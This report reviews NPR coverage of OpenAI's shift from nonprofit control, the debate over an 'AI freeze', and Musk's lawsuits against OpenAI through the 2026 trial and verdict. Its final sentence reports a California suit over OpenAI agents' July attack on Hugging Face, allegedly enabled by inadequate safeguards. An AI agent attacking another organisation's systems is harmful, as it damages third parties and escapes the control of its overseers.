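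To make up for some of this, the Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many. Not For Private Gain warns that this could reward the Foundation for favouring speed when the public might need caution. It also criticises the loss of an earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI itself. Still, it considers the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which seems right because that plan gave the charity money but no special authority over safety.

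Allyn's account explains the pressure to loosen nonprofit control better than the resistance to it. In 2023 he described a struggle between two groups inside OpenAI, but by 2025 several of the people defending the mission had left, and the officials who preserved the nonprofit's power had never worked there.

### Allyn and the “AI freeze”

Allyn's NPR article of September 23, 2026, on a proposed "AI freeze" discussed the argument that a slowdown urged on safety grounds could strengthen the largest AI companies. If governments stopped everyone from building more powerful models, the companies with the best existing models could keep selling them while smaller rivals lost the chance to catch up.

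Supporters of a freeze can reply that the largest companies are also the most likely to build something dangerous, so a freeze that binds them is worth having even if it protects their market. Governments could address the lost competition separately, for example by regulating prices or requiring companies to share access. Whether a freeze entrenched the leaders would also depend on its terms, since one that applied only to the most powerful systems would leave smaller companies free to improve.

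This makes it harder to sort people into idealists and technologists by whether they want AI to move quickly. An executive could support a slowdown because they fear the technology, want to hold off competitors, or both. A company that stopped on its own would give better evidence of its motives, because it would lose business to rivals. OpenAI promises something like this in its charter. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. The attorneys general had OpenAI Group adopt the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally. Even so, a company that refuses to stop alone may sincerely want a rule that stops everyone, since it has reason to fear that a rival will use any pause to get ahead.

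## Musk's lawsuit and other legal fights, 2024 to 2026

Elon Musk sued OpenAI on February 29, 2024, months before the plan to end nonprofit control became public. He argued that the company had already broken the promise on which he had helped found it. Juliana Kim wrote NPR's story on the suit the next day, and Allyn contributed to it. NHPR carried the story as *Elon Musk sues OpenAI for choosing profits over 'the benefit of humanity'*. Allyn does not appear to have reported on the later stages of the case or on Musk's 2025 attempt to buy OpenAI.

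According to Kim, Musk's lawyers said he had given OpenAI money, time and help with recruiting on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology public. They objected to the for-profit arm, to Microsoft's exclusive licence to some of the technology, and to OpenAI's secrecy about the design of its latest model. Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to open its research to the public and to stop its executives and Microsoft from profiting from it. Any damages would go to charity.

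Kim connected the suit to the “dueling sides” of OpenAI, an idea similar to Allyn's two tribes. She wrote that fear of OpenAI releasing products too quickly had partly led to Altman's dismissal, a less cautious account than Allyn's. WilmerHale rejected that explanation in its review a week later.

Kim also reported that Musk had launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and that early access to its chatbot required a paid subscription to X, his social network. She did not discuss whether the suit might help xAI, which could have used any research that a court made OpenAI publish. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*, reported that Altman feared the suit was a ruse to get OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI had originally promised open research, so a sincere founder might also have asked a court to make it publish.

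### From state court to federal court

Musk also had to show that he was entitled to sue. People who give money to a charity usually cannot control what it does afterwards. Dana Brakman Reiser, an expert on nonprofit law, told Fortune (2024) that generally only a charity's other directors or an attorney general could bring this type of case. She considered nonprofits abandoning their missions a real concern but was less sure that Musk was the person to raise it.

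Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. His lawyers called the new case a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and accused Altman and others of exploiting Musk's fear of AI to deceive him, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*.

This is much harsher than Allyn's account. Allyn thought the founders had meant what they said and then discovered how much AI costs, whereas Musk's lawyers described a deception from the start. The founders' next steps fit Allyn's version better. By 2017 they were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018.

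The federal suit originally contained 26 claims. The court dismissed three that Musk had brought on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit because he had no standing to do so, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026). In November 2024 he asked for an injunction to halt the restructuring before trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered to hear the central claims early. Her refusal did not settle whether the restructuring was lawful, since a court needs unusually strong reasons to intervene before it has heard the evidence.

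### The takeover bid

On February 10, 2025, while the judge was considering that request, Musk, xAI and a group of investment firms offered about $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the bidders wanted to turn the company back into a charitable research lab, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead.

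Two days later Musk offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its move to become a for-profit, according to Botros (2025) in *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid*. The board unanimously rejected the bid on February 14, as Ghaffary and Metz (2025) reported in *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*.

Altman suggested that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. In the interview *Emergency pod*, Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, said most people saw the bid as a tactic to raise the amount OpenAI would have to pay its own charity for giving up control. In January, press reports had put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. The nonprofit eventually received a stake worth about $130 billion.

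It is hard to say how much of that increase the bid caused, because OpenAI's total value also rose steeply during 2025 and two attorneys general were examining the terms. Still, a charity's directors would have struggled to justify accepting $30 billion for something another buyer had just valued at three times as much.

The bid is also awkward for Musk's case, because he was complaining in court that private investors had captured a charity while offering to hand it to a group that included his own for-profit AI company.

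### The two claims that reached trial

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The case went ahead. By April 2026 four claims remained against OpenAI and its leaders, and Musk dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Without those claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had set out to deceive him.

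Musk's main remaining claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for the purpose for which donors gave them. A museum, for instance, can open a shop to help pay for its collection, but it may breach the trust if it moves the collection into the shop and sells it. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had done something similar by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business it created in 2019 and treating the nonprofit as a “shell”.

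To win, Musk had to show that his donations had created such a duty. He gave about $38 million, according to reports from the trial, though he claimed more than $44 million in his first complaint. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, told the jury that the money came with no conditions. Musk's lawyers argued that he had standing because OpenAI and Altman had solicited the donations and the law lets a donor sue a charity that asks for money and then misuses it, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

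The other claim was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk's side said OpenAI's leaders and investors had grown rich on assets that should have served the charity. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the trust by investing in the company.

Musk asked the court to make the defendants pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also wanted the court to undo the for-profit business and remove Altman and Brockman. OpenAI said he had changed his demands only weeks before the trial and called the change a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

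These demands would not have paid Musk directly, which counts in his favour, but they could have crippled one of xAI's main competitors. Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, told Ruwitch (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that he understood the aim was to “stop OpenAI in its tracks”. The demands would also have reopened the settlement the attorneys general had negotiated six months earlier.

### The trial and the verdict

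The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's lawyers used old emails and texts to argue that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and objected only because he would not run it. Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control AGI. Under cross-examination, Musk said that xAI had “partly” used OpenAI's models to train its own through distillation, in which one AI model learns to imitate another.

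The lawyers also showed that Musk had kept track of OpenAI after his relationships there began to deteriorate. Shivon Zilis, who served on OpenAI's board and is the mother of four of his children, texted him to ask whether she should keep passing him information, and he said yes, Rachael Myrow of the San Francisco station KQED told NPR (2026).

The most important issue turned out to be what Musk knew and when. Under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, he could not sue over harm he had known about for too long. The cut-off for the charitable trust claim was August 5, 2021, three years before he filed the federal suit. The American Bazaar reported later cut-offs for the other claims: August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment and November 14, 2021, for the claim against Microsoft.

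Musk's lawyers therefore needed to show that the breach was recent. They argued that OpenAI abandoned openness and safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI argued that anything Musk could complain about had happened years earlier.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the advisory jury's finding, but she said substantial evidence supported it and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

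So the court did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI broke one. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* makes this point and adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's promises. Both sides claimed more than the jury found. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed the suit was a “hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor”. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

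Allyn's explanation helps show why the deadline for suing was a problem for Musk. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019. If commercial interests gained influence gradually after that, a donor might reasonably have waited at each stage to see whether the mission would survive. By the time the change was obvious, it could be too late to sue over the early steps. But a deadline also protects people who relied on those steps, including employees who took shares and investors who put in billions.

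The attorneys general did not have to prove they were OpenAI donors, and they had already used their power to get commitments on safety and control. Their settlement did not produce a court ruling on the founding promise either.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) describes his plan to appeal, not a filed appeal. Winning an appeal on the deadline would not by itself establish that OpenAI broke its promise, because no jury has yet considered that question.

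### How NPR covered the trial

John Ruwitch, who normally covers Chinese affairs, wrote NPR's main stories on the trial, and Myrow reported from the courtroom. Much of this coverage was about Musk and Altman themselves. On April 29, Myrow said both men needed to come across as “principled and credible”. Two weeks later, the journalist Mike Isaac told NPR's listeners that the case came down to “which billionaire you believe” (WRKF, 2026).

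Allyn had mainly described an organisation, and his account would have made sense with a different chief executive. The change of emphasis in 2026 is understandable, since a trial has named parties and witnesses who may be lying. Gonzalez Rogers said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), but the verdict ultimately depended on dates.

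Ruwitch also addressed the larger question by quoting Jill Fisch, a professor of business law at the University of Pennsylvania, who asked whether there are limits on a company's freedom to change course after people have backed it for its social purpose. Her question is closer to Allyn's subject, and it would still be a good one even if both men were completely honest.

The focus on character produced evidence about trust in Altman. When asked in court whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times when he had not. Mira Murati accused him of creating chaos among senior staff but acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Her testimony suggests that colleagues could distrust Altman and still think OpenAI was better off with him.

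During the trial, NPR disclosed that Microsoft is one of its financial supporters, which was necessary because Microsoft was a defendant. NPR added the note to Ruwitch's stories, and a host read it on air after Myrow's April 29 interview. NHPR's copy of Kim's 2024 story has no such note, although Musk was already making accusations about Microsoft then. Ruwitch reported the claim against Microsoft and the size of its investment plainly, and his stories do not obviously favour the company.

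### Other lawsuits

Musk's companies also fought OpenAI in other court cases. xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, but a judge found that xAI had failed to show this and dismissed the case in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July. Under its new name, SpaceXAI, it also claimed that Apple's deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone broke competition law. It settled with Apple but continued its case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. These cases make it more plausible that rivalry was a motive for Musk in the charity case, though he may have had others.

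Allyn gave more attention to a lawsuit by The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission. In January 2025, Allyn (2025) reported in *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* that the newspaper wanted billions of dollars and the destruction of ChatGPT's dataset. OpenAI relied on fair use, a legal doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, especially when the result is new and does not compete with the original. A judge let the main claims proceed that March, as Allyn (2025) reported in *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*. This is a dispute over property, because the Times could make the same claim against a company that had never promised to benefit humanity. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs Brockman's journal, which had come to light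 in Musk's suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The combined suits by authors and publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents writers.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.
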